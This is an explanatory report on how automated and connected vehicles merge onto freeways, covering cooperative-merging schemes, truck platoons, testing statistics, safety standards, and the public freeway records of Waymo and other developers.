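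The Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* describes how a merging vehicle reaches an agreement with a platoon, a line of vehicles that use radio to follow each other closely. The merging vehicle sends a request to the platoon's leader. Once the leader has accepted and the vehicle has received the platoon's rules, it follows its planned path onto the mainline. The prototype doesn't allow this negotiation to start until the merging vehicle is at least beside the mainline. This loses much of the advantage of radio, because the reference car on a 100 m acceleration lane then has only 3.4 seconds before it can no longer stop.

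The U.S. Department of Transportation (2021) reports that its researchers tested a combination of platooning, cooperative merging and coordinated speeds with research vehicles on the I-95 Express Lanes in Virginia. They did most of the testing with the road closed to other traffic, and the lead vehicle copied speeds from a simulation to stand in for the effect of that traffic. They then repeated the tests in light traffic. The tests are evidence that the equipment works, but not that human drivers will leave the new gaps open.

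### Which car sent the message?

Before two cars can cooperate, each has to match the messages it receives to the vehicles its sensors detect. Liu, Jahedinia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging* that most merging schemes assume this happens instantly. Satellite positions are typically wrong by 1 to 5 m, while radar distances are accurate to about 0.1 m. A position sent to a ramp car may therefore fit a connected car in the nearest lane and an unconnected car beside it equally well.

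The method compares the two measurements repeatedly because a single comparison is not enough for identification. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 1.4 m in each direction, a test that keeps 95 percent of true matches has to allow a mismatch of about 3.5 m, roughly the width of a lane. Identification takes about 3.5 seconds and can't start until the ramp car's radar has a clear view of the mainline.

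In the reference merge on a 100 m lane, this delay would rule out cooperation if the view opened only at the start of the lane, because the car would finish identifying its partner a tenth of a second after it could no longer stop before the lane ended. In the earlier example, a delay of 3.5 seconds would cut B's available time from 10.8 to 7.3 seconds and more than double its braking, to 2.1 m/s².

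Liu and colleagues measured the effect on 200 pairs of vehicles that they selected from the German exiD recordings because the two came dangerously close. Software drove the ramp car and, where both cars were connected, the mainline car too. These are the averages for the 100 pairs that merged earlier in the lane:

| Case | Time between the cars at the merge | Variation in the ramp car's acceleration | Fuel used by the mainline car |
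| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded human drivers | 0.60 s | 1.01 m/s² | 78 mL |
| Only the ramp car is connected | 1.77 s | 2.01 m/s² | 78 mL |
| Both connected, 3.5 s to identify | 1.80 s | 1.08 m/s² | 51 mL |
| Both connected, instant identification | 1.80 s | 0.96 m/s² | 35 mL |

The times between the cars are not evidence of safety, because the software had to aim for 1.8 seconds and the mainline drivers in the second row repeated their recorded movements. The other columns show that a ramp car changed speed about twice as harshly when it had to do all the adjusting itself as when it had a cooperating partner. Identification removed only some of the benefit, most visibly for the mainline car.

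A roadside unit that detects every vehicle near the merge could remove most of this delay by matching the connected vehicles to their messages. The ramp car would then know which vehicle it is coordinating with before its own sensors could detect that vehicle. However, someone would have to pay for a unit at each ramp.

### What changes as more vehicles have a radio

A technology's penetration rate is the share of vehicles that have it. If an agreement needs a radio in both the ramp car and the car that will end up behind it, and connected vehicles are spread randomly through traffic, the chance that both have one is the square of the penetration rate. An agreement is then possible in 1 merge in 100 at a penetration rate of 10 percent, 9 in 100 at 30 percent, and 36 in 100 at 60 percent.

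Schemes that need a radio only on the mainline do better. If sensors detect the ramp car, a connected mainline car can make room for it even if the ramp car has no radio, so when 10 percent of cars are connected, about one merge in ten benefits. In their review of earlier work, Chen, van Arem and Wang describe automated mainline cars that create larger gaps for human-driven ramp cars within their detection range. In another scheme, connected cars combine small spaces in the traffic into one long gap. When a connected car slows, the drivers behind it have to slow too, so they help without knowing it. However, an unconnected driver in the next lane may move into the gap before the ramp car reaches it.

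Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative control method for freeway ramp merging in mixed traffic environments*, simulated a scheme that chooses a gap and which cars adjust so the ramp car can merge into it. The car behind the gap can slow, the car ahead can speed up, both can adjust, or the ramp car can do all the adjusting. The options available depend on which cars are connected. A tree search explores them, following promising branches and abandoning those that would need impossible acceleration. The scheme assumes that human drivers on the mainline hold their speed.

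With only 20 percent of vehicles connected and 2,200 vehicles per hour split evenly between ramp and mainline, the scheme cut total travel time by 12 percent compared with no control. With 60 percent connected and the heaviest demand, it cut average delay by 69 percent compared with no control and 25 percent compared with a simple controller that reacts to gaps as they change. This suggests that most of the gain comes from having some control, and a smaller part from searching for the best plan.

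More connected vehicles didn't always reduce delay. At 1,800 vehicles per hour, the average delay was 2.4 seconds per vehicle with 20 percent connected, 3.4 seconds with 40 percent and 2.0 seconds with 60 percent. The researchers suggest that the increase at 40 percent may come from friction between two kinds of driving. But each simulation lasted three minutes, long enough for only about 90 vehicles to arrive, so chance could also explain a difference of one second. With traffic split evenly between the mainline and the ramp, the mainline carried only 900 vehicles per hour, half the reference flow. The simulation also left out communication delays and sensor errors.

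The HCOMC scheme is similar but covers only six vehicles around one merge. The cooperating mainline car can slow or change lanes, and the software balances safety, fuel use and efficiency. With five-second headways and 90 percent of vehicles connected, traffic settled 16.6 seconds after the merge, compared with 22.5 seconds under a first-in, first-out rule, and fuel use barely changed. With more room in the second lane, the cooperating car moved over and traffic settled in 11.8 seconds instead of 26.1, but fuel use rose by 3 percent.

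With 30 percent of vehicles connected, the advantage in settling time shrank to 1.6 seconds (18.8 against 20.4). But the results for 60 and 90 percent are identical to the last digit in both safety distance and settling time. The outcome probably depended on whether the one car next to the gap was connected, and a handful of scenarios can't show how often that car would be connected on a real road.

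### Learning to cooperate

Developers can train many vehicles together in simulation, using multi-agent reinforcement learning, instead of computing a plan for each merge. *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) gave all automated cars the same neural network and let them learn from each other's experience. After training, each car decides for itself every 0.1 seconds whether to change lanes, accelerate, brake or adjust its following gap. A roadside unit supplies the average speed and density of traffic before the merge, at the merge and on the ramp, along with queue lengths.

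The simulated road had a 100 m merging zone and much more traffic than it could carry. A merge counted as successful if the ramp vehicle neither collided nor came to a stop. The table compares Z-Merge with a scheme that only adjusts gaps on the mainline:

| Automated vehicles | Z-Merge: successful merges | Z-Merge: automated cars that collided | Gap control only: successful merges | Gap control only: automated cars that collided |
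| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16% | 6.3% | 16% | 0% |
| 20% | 51% | 5.0% | 28% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 85% | 4.3% | 45% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 93% | 2.7% | 59% | 0.07% |

At 5 percent, the zone information and learned lane changes produced no more successful merges than gap control did, and they led to many more collisions. At 60 percent, Z-Merge got far more vehicles onto the highway, but 2.7 percent of the automated cars still crashed, which is far more than any road authority could accept. Gap control was much safer because its cars never changed lanes, though long queues formed behind the cars that were making room.

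The training reward helps explain the crashes. A collision and a lane change each score −1 before weighting, so the penalty for a crash is larger only if the weights, which Ibork and colleagues chose by experiment, make it so. As with a single car learning to merge, the network learns to take risks that increase its expected reward.

### Truck platoons

Platoons save fuel and road space by leaving gaps too short for other vehicles to enter, so a platoon in the nearest lane blocks merging vehicles along its whole length. Three trucks, each 16.5 m long, driving at 85 km/h with gaps of 0.7 seconds plus 3 m, form a line of about 89 m. The line takes nine seconds to pass a car that enters the acceleration lane at 50 km/h and stays at that speed.

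Wang, van Maarseveen and colleagues (2019), in *Benefits and Risks of Truck Platooning on Freeway Operations Near Entrance Ramp*, simulated 388 combinations of traffic, platoon size, following gap and share of trucks able to form platoons. They modelled the road on the Dutch A67, a busy freight route, with a 350 m acceleration lane. When a quarter of trucks could form platoons, at most 0.2 percent of entering vehicles failed to merge before the lane ended. When all trucks could, about 3 percent failed in free-flowing traffic and 5.7 percent in congestion, or 57 vehicles an hour.

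Shorter gaps between the trucks led to fewer failures. Both the 0.3-second and the 0.7-second gaps were too short to merge into, so the longer gap only made the platoon a longer obstacle. Platoons of three trucks caused more failures than platoons of two.

The researchers tried three remedies. When trucks could yield by opening a gap, every vehicle merged. Letting trucks change lanes cut failures by up to half in congestion but had almost no effect in free-flowing traffic, because the next lane was too busy or too fast for a truck to enter. Widening the gap between trucks from 0.7 to 0.9 seconds, just long enough for a determined driver to merge, cut failures by 35 to 60 percent in free-flowing traffic but had no noticeable effect in congestion.

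With all trucks in platoons, yielding reduced the gain in the road's maximum flow only modestly, from 19 to 15 percent. The comparison makes platoons that don't yield look better than they should, because the simulation deleted vehicles that failed to merge. On a real road, those vehicles would stop or use the shoulder, and probably hold up others.

The remedy didn't depend on merging vehicles having radios, since most of them in these simulations were human-driven cars without one. But the trucks need early warning, because a truck that widens its gap by 25 m, slowing and then speeding up at 0.5 m/s², takes 14 seconds and covers about 300 m. On a ramp with a blocked view, a roadside unit would have to alert the platoon well before the trucks' own sensors detect the merging car.

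### When people are still driving

Simulated drivers follow equations, so experiments with people are a useful check on simulations. In the Federal Highway Administration's driving-simulator study, half of the participants drove manually and half had a Level 3 system that could merge by itself. Half of each group received a radio alert. Every participant merged four times, next to platoons of one, three, five and seven automated vehicles with gaps of 0.7 seconds. To create urgency, the researchers asked them to imagine driving to a doctor's appointment they couldn't easily rebook.

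The alert gave the platoon's size and suggested merging behind it. This was useful because a seven-car platoon at 88.5 km/h is about 138 m long and takes 5.6 seconds to pass a fixed point. But the platoon didn't make room, so the study tested advance information and not negotiation.

The researchers found only some evidence that automation and alerts changed drivers' behaviour, mostly with the larger platoons. Participants also seemed unsure which features were active, and the car didn't always behave as they expected. In a Level 3 system, a driver who doesn't understand why the car is slowing on the ramp may take over and try to enter the platoon instead of following the system's plan.

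Testing one participant at a time can't show how two people react to each other during a cooperative merge. Researchers have therefore linked two driving simulators to a traffic simulation to study heavy trucks entering a highway with radio guidance. A person driving on the mainline can then ignore or misread the truck's request, which a simulated driver would do only if programmed to.

### Lost and false messages

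Losing an occasional position broadcast does little harm. If a vehicle broadcasts ten times a second and each message independently has a 30 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing five in a row is about 0.2 percent. Even that half-second gap causes only a small error in the car's predicted position, as with the radio delays at Airport West. Real losses tend to cluster, for example when a truck blocks the signal, so longer gaps are more common than this calculation implies.

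Agreements between vehicles are fragile because messages can get lost. Suppose the ramp car asks a highway car to make room, and the highway car's acceptance gets lost. The highway car makes room, but the ramp car receives no reply. The ramp car could confirm each acceptance it receives, but that confirmation could get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

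A merge doesn't need that certainty if each vehicle acts safely when a message is missing. Car B can start making room as soon as it accepts, and the ramp car can treat the acceptance as a forecast and move over only after its sensors confirm the gap. A lost message then delays B by about a second. In the scheme by Liu and colleagues, a ramp car whose radio link fails falls back on its own sensors. This works only if the car can still stop or reach another gap when the link fails. On a 100 m acceleration lane, a system loses that protection if it relies on radio to enter faster than 68 km/h.

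False messages are a harder problem. Connected vehicles sign their messages digitally, which shows that the sender has a valid certificate but not that its reported position is correct. A faulty or hacked car could report a vehicle that doesn't exist and make the ramp car slow down unnecessarily. It could also accept the ramp car's request and then not yield, which is more dangerous if the ramp car has already passed the last point where it could stop.

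Comparing radioed positions with radar identifies connected cars, and it can also catch many false positions. If a car reports a position in clear view of the radar but never appears there, the report is probably an error or a fake. This check works only once the mainline is in view. The messages are most useful when a barrier blocks the view, but then the ramp car has to trust them or check them against a roadside sensor.

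### Is radio necessary?

Vehicles can make room for each other without exchanging messages. In a 2005 simulation study, Davis reported that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead, smooths out traffic jams but had not substantially helped merging. A car that follows only the car ahead in its own lane does not make room for cars on the ramp. Davis then made the equipped cars also keep a safe distance from the vehicle just ahead in the other lane, which opened a gap before the two lanes met. With half of the vehicles equipped and moderate ramp traffic, this raised throughput by about 20 percent.

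Sensors could supply everything Davis's rule needs if the two roads are in view of each other. The Federal Highway Administration also cites a 2015 study by Wang and colleagues in which simulated automated vehicles without radio predicted human drivers' responses and merged more efficiently and with less risk than human drivers did. In the Delft trials, two people usually took only a second or two to settle who would go first, just by watching each other's motion.

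Judging a driver's intention from the car's motion also doesn't depend on how many vehicles have radios, and where the view is clear, radio isn't obviously faster. Identifying which car sent a message takes about 3.5 seconds, and the planner in the earlier example needed about four seconds to judge intention from motion alone. But a message can contain a plan for the next several seconds, which a car's motion can't show until the car begins to carry it out.

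Radio is much more useful on ramps where a wall or a hill hides the mainline until the last moment, because vehicles can't signal through their motion if neither can detect the other. While few vehicles are connected, a radio in the merging car alone isn't enough, because most of the hidden cars send nothing. The merging car needs either a roadside unit that detects them all or a lane long enough to wait until it can see them.

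## What have tests and real roads shown so far?

Nearly all the merging software described in the last two sections has been tested only in simulated traffic. Simulated merges cost little and put nobody at risk, so developers can run thousands of them, but passing means little if the simulated traffic doesn't behave like real traffic. Service on real roads is better evidence, but the companies that run automated vehicles publish almost nothing specifically about merges.

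### Simulated ramps, recordings and test tracks

The simplest test is a straight simulated ramp beside one or two mainline lanes, where the other cars follow fixed rules. It lets researchers compare planners under identical conditions and weed out bad ones. However, the software being tested doesn't always drive the merging car. In the standard merging scenario of highway-env, an open-source simulator popular with researchers, it drives a mainline car that has to make room for a vehicle coming from the ramp, so a high score there shows that the software yields well but doesn't show that it can merge.

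Researchers can also test the software in replayed recordings of real traffic. Two recordings the US government made in 2005, on US Highway 101 and Interstate 80 in California, have served as merging tests for almost two decades, and the German exiD recordings are a newer alternative. Because the replayed cars can't react to the car under test, replay is most reliable when the software does what the recorded driver did.

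Recordings also contain very few failures. If human drivers crash once in a million merges, a set of 10,000 recorded merges has about a 1 percent chance of including a crash.

Reactive simulation uses a model of driver behavior to make the surrounding cars respond to the automated vehicle. The nuPlan benchmark, from the automated-driving company Motional, scores the same planner against both replayed and reactive traffic, but its recordings come from city streets. Results in reactive simulation depend heavily on how willing the simulated drivers are to yield.

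A test track adds real tyres, sensors and delays. The reference merge needs a track at least 610 m long, because the mainline car takes 257 m to reach 100 km/h at 1.5 m/s², travels another 257 m while the entering car accelerates, and then needs 96 m to stop at 4 m/s². There are few other vehicles, and their drivers are staff or robots following a script, so a track can show whether a car carries out a merge correctly but not how it copes with drivers who don't know about the test.

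### What the standards cover

UN Regulation 157, from 2020, sets the conditions for approving Level 3 systems that drive on highways. At first it covered only keeping a car in its lane at up to 60 km/h. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. The regulation has no test for entering from a ramp, because the human drives onto the highway and then switches the system on.

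It does cover the other side of a merge, where another vehicle moves into the lane ahead. Under the original rule, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision when the other vehicle enters the lane is longer than Δv/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds, where Δv is the difference in speed. This is the time a car needs if it reacts after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the system is driving at 60 km/h and a car enters at 30 km/h, the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a distance of 8.7 m. An approved car on the mainline should therefore avoid hitting vehicles that merge very close in front of it, but approval doesn't show that the car could make the same merge itself.

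ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, includes merging zones in its test scenarios for highways. Each scenario combines a road shape, a manoeuvre by the tested vehicle and the movements of the vehicles around it. Engineers use traffic data to find the range of speeds and distances that is reasonably foreseeable in each scenario. The system should avoid every crash that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented.

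The number of merges to test grows quickly with each factor that varies. Testing five values each for lane length, ramp speed, mainline speed, headway, the car's position in the gap and the reaction of the driver behind would require 15,625 different merges. At ten an hour on a test track, testing them all would take about 195 eight-hour days, so developers run most of them in simulation and repeat a selection on the track.

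A pass under ISO 34502 would show that the system handles merges within the tested ranges about as well as a careful driver. It wouldn't show how often conditions on real ramps fall outside those ranges, for example because a parapet hides the mainline or a truck hides an overtaking car. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that fixed scenarios can't produce the overall crash rate that regulators need to decide whether a system benefits the public.

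Their alternative, developed mainly at the University of Michigan, has two parts. The first resembles a driving test and puts the vehicle through set situations, such as following another car or reacting to one that cuts in. The second runs the vehicle through simulated everyday traffic and measures how often crashes happen, including crashes between other vehicles. Those crashes matter for merging because a car can join the mainline untouched and still cause a rear-end collision when drivers behind it brake.

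Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both parts of their safety assessment to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on the university's test track. The system had 6 of the 14 skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Autoware is a research platform, and the crash rate covers all its driving, so the result can't be applied to commercial robotaxis or to merging. The study does show that an outside tester can find serious weaknesses without access to a system's code.

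### How many merges without a crash are enough?

If each merge has a probability p of ending in a crash, the chance of completing n merges without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n merges without a crash, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Nobody has a good figure for how often human drivers crash while merging from a ramp, so this estimate assumes one crash per million merges. In NHTSA's 2023 figures, about 1.5 of every 1,000 vehicles that crashed while merging or changing lanes were in fatal crashes. At those rates, there would be about one fatal crash per 660 million merges. The last column of the table assumes that each car in a fleet of 4,488, the number of Waymo vehicles reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*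 (Rivers, 2026), merges five times a day.

| Rate to rule out | Merges needed without such a crash | Time for 4,488 cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 crash in 1,000 merges | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 crash in 100,000 merges | 300,000 | 13 days |
| 1 crash in 1 million merges | 3 million | 4.5 months |
| 1 fatal crash in 660 million merges | 2 billion | 240 years |

A large fleet could therefore show within months that it merges about as safely as people do, counting crashes of every severity, but showing this for fatal crashes would take too long to be useful. The simulations in the earlier sections ran 20 to 1,000 merges per planner, which is enough for the first row of the table at most.

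A system that crashes half as often as human drivers has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3 million merges without a crash, so even a good system can fail a test that allows no crashes. Testers can allow some crashes if they collect more merges. With one crash in n merges, the upper limit on the crash rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim takes about 4.7 million merges.

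The rule also assumes that the counted merges resemble the ones the system will face later. Three million merges on 400 m acceleration lanes are weak evidence of how it will perform on a 100 m lane behind a wall. Software changes cause a similar problem, because a fleet updated every few weeks never collects 4.5 months of merges with one version. Someone then has to judge how much of the older record still applies.

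Simulation can estimate a crash rate from fewer merges by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for this, a method called importance sampling. Liu and colleagues use it for the second part of their assessment. Suppose one mainline driver in 10,000 speeds up to close the gap just as another car merges. The simulator makes one driver in ten do it, and counts each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 simulated merges then produce 20 such crashes, the estimated rate is 20/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one crash in 50,000 merges. Ordinary simulation would need 50,000 merges to produce one crash on average.

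The correction is only as accurate as the figure of one driver in 10,000. If the true share is one in 1,000, the real crash rate is ten times the estimate. For merging, this figure is hard to obtain because it depends on how drivers treat a recognisable automated vehicle at a ramp, which nobody has measured well.

Testers can also count near misses, such as merges after which the car behind has to brake hard. These happen often enough to measure in a few thousand merges, and they reveal a system that relies on other drivers' reactions to avoid crashes. But estimating a crash rate from near misses requires knowing how many near misses there are per crash, and the ratio for human drivers may not hold for software.

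### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo has the longest public record of driverless cars on freeways. By 2013, when it was still Google's self-driving project, its cars could drive on freeways while an employee supervised, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A decade later, in January 2024, Waymo announced driverless freeway trips for its own employees in Phoenix (*From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing*).

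Waymo began public freeway service in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* cites millions of miles of freeway driving as preparation. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the tests on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads included transitions between freeways and surface streets, where ramps are. Neither source gives the number of merges or failed merges.

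If an average freeway trip is ten miles long, a million freeway miles include roughly 100,000 merges from a ramp. If none of those merges led to a crash, that would put the crash rate below one in 33,000 merges. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 30 million freeway miles without a merging crash.

Waymo's later freeway problems had causes other than merging. In April and May 2026, its cars in Phoenix and the Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. Waymo paused freeway trips in May and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It updated the software and began returning to freeways at the end of July, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

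The problem came back between October 1 and November 6, when at least eight more vehicles entered closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo changed its software on November 6 to reduce the risk. A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective November 11. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department acted because three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars slow or hold back all lanes. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, the original three plus Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo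 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic. The company was still working on the fix for closed lanes and knew of no collisions or injuries from those incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were still off the freeways at the end of November. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they can return to freeways in California.

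None of the reported reasons involves a car failing to find a gap or cutting someone off. This is weak evidence that Waymo's merges went well, because regulators act on hazards they hear about, and a hesitant merge that makes a few drivers brake usually goes unreported. Waymo also chooses its own routes, so it can avoid the worst ramps.

The fault could still matter at a ramp. If cones closed the last 93 m of a 193 m acceleration lane, the reference car would have to start braking within the first 55 m to stop in time, instead of the first 123 m. A car that relied on its map and recognised the cones only after 80 m could no longer stop before them, so it would have to merge at once, whatever the traffic, or hit them.

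### Crash records and merging

No company or regulator appears to have published a crash rate per merge for automated vehicles. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and these reports are the main public source of data on these crashes in the United States. They don't include the number of miles or merges, so they aren't enough to calculate a rate.

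*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing the mix of crash types in driverless vehicles' reports with the mix for human drivers. The study covers every company that files reports, but a crash type's share of all crashes doesn't show how often merges end in a crash. If merging crashes made up 2 percent of a fleet's crashes and 4 percent of human drivers' crashes, the fleet might merge more safely, or it might use fewer ramps. The reports also run only from 2021 to 2024, before any Waymo customer could take a driverless freeway trip, so they include very few merges at highway speed.

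Waymo publishes its mileage, which makes its record much more useful, though not for judging how its cars handle ramps. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The human figures cover only surface streets, not freeways. According to an earlier edition of the page, Waymo had too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and planned to report them separately once it had enough.

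The page sorts crashes into 11 types, none of which is merging. A failed merge would probably count as a sideways collision between two vehicles or a front-to-rear one. Waymo had 12 sideways collisions with injuries where human drivers would have had about 68, a reduction of 82 percent. For front-to-rear collisions the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48 percent. A car that merges too slowly is likely to be hit from behind, so Waymo's advantage is smallest in the type of crash that matters most at a ramp. But these are city figures, many of them presumably from queues and traffic lights, so we can't use them to predict how its cars merge at 100 km/h.

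Freeway evidence will also take longer to collect because freeways are safer per mile. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) found that human drivers' fatal crash rate in the 50 largest US urban areas was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. A fleet therefore needs about 2.3 times as many miles on freeways as on surface streets to show the same percentage reduction in fatal crashes. Waymo still considered such crashes too rare for a direct comparison on any kind of road.

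An August 2018 collision report filed in California describes almost exactly the failure that researchers call freezing. An Apple test car in automated mode was joining the Lawrence Expressway near Sunnyvale and had slowed to less than 1 mph (1.6 km/h) while it waited for a safe gap. A Nissan Leaf doing about 15 mph (24 km/h) hit it from behind. The damage was minor and nobody was hurt. The software is long obsolete, and one crash can't show how often this happens, but this one shows that a car can be hit from behind on an entrance because it waited too cautiously.

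### Trucks, Tesla and tests in China

Aurora, a developer of automated trucks, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 and passed 100,000 driverless miles that autumn. Long routes like this include few merges per mile. At about 240 miles a trip, 100,000 miles is only about 400 trips. If each trip had two entrances and none went wrong, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 270. Aurora has driven much farther since then but hasn't published a separate count of merges. The most detailed public figures for automated trucks at entrances still come from the Shin-Tomei trials in Japan. Those trials covered 122 merges, so even a perfect record couldn't rule out a crash rate of about 2.5 percent.

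Tesla has far more merges to draw on, since its customers use its driver-supervised system on ramps every day. The company publishes average distances between collisions but no figures for merging. Those distances also reflect the system and its supervisor together, because a driver who brakes or steers away from a bad merge prevents a crash that would have counted against the software. The number of times drivers take over per 1,000 merges would be more informative. Volunteers do log their takeovers on a public website, but they choose to take part and decide for themselves what to record.

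Frequent success can also make drivers supervise less carefully. Suppose the system needs help in one merge out of 200. A commuter who merges twice each working day would go about five months between problems, long enough to stop watching closely. The system would look excellent to its owner, but if nobody stepped in, it would be thousands of times less reliable than a human driver who crashes once in a million merges.

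Chinese carmakers advertise driver-assistance systems that drive from on-ramp to off-ramp. In July 2025, the car-information platform Dongchedi tested 36 models in staged hazards, including six on a highway closed to other traffic. No model passed all six. The highway hazards included a construction site and another vehicle pushing in from the side. The test with the other vehicle, like UN Regulation 157, covers the car already on the mainline, not the one trying to enter. A single pass is also weak evidence that a car can handle a staged hazard, because at 95 percent confidence its failure rate could still be as high as 95 percent.
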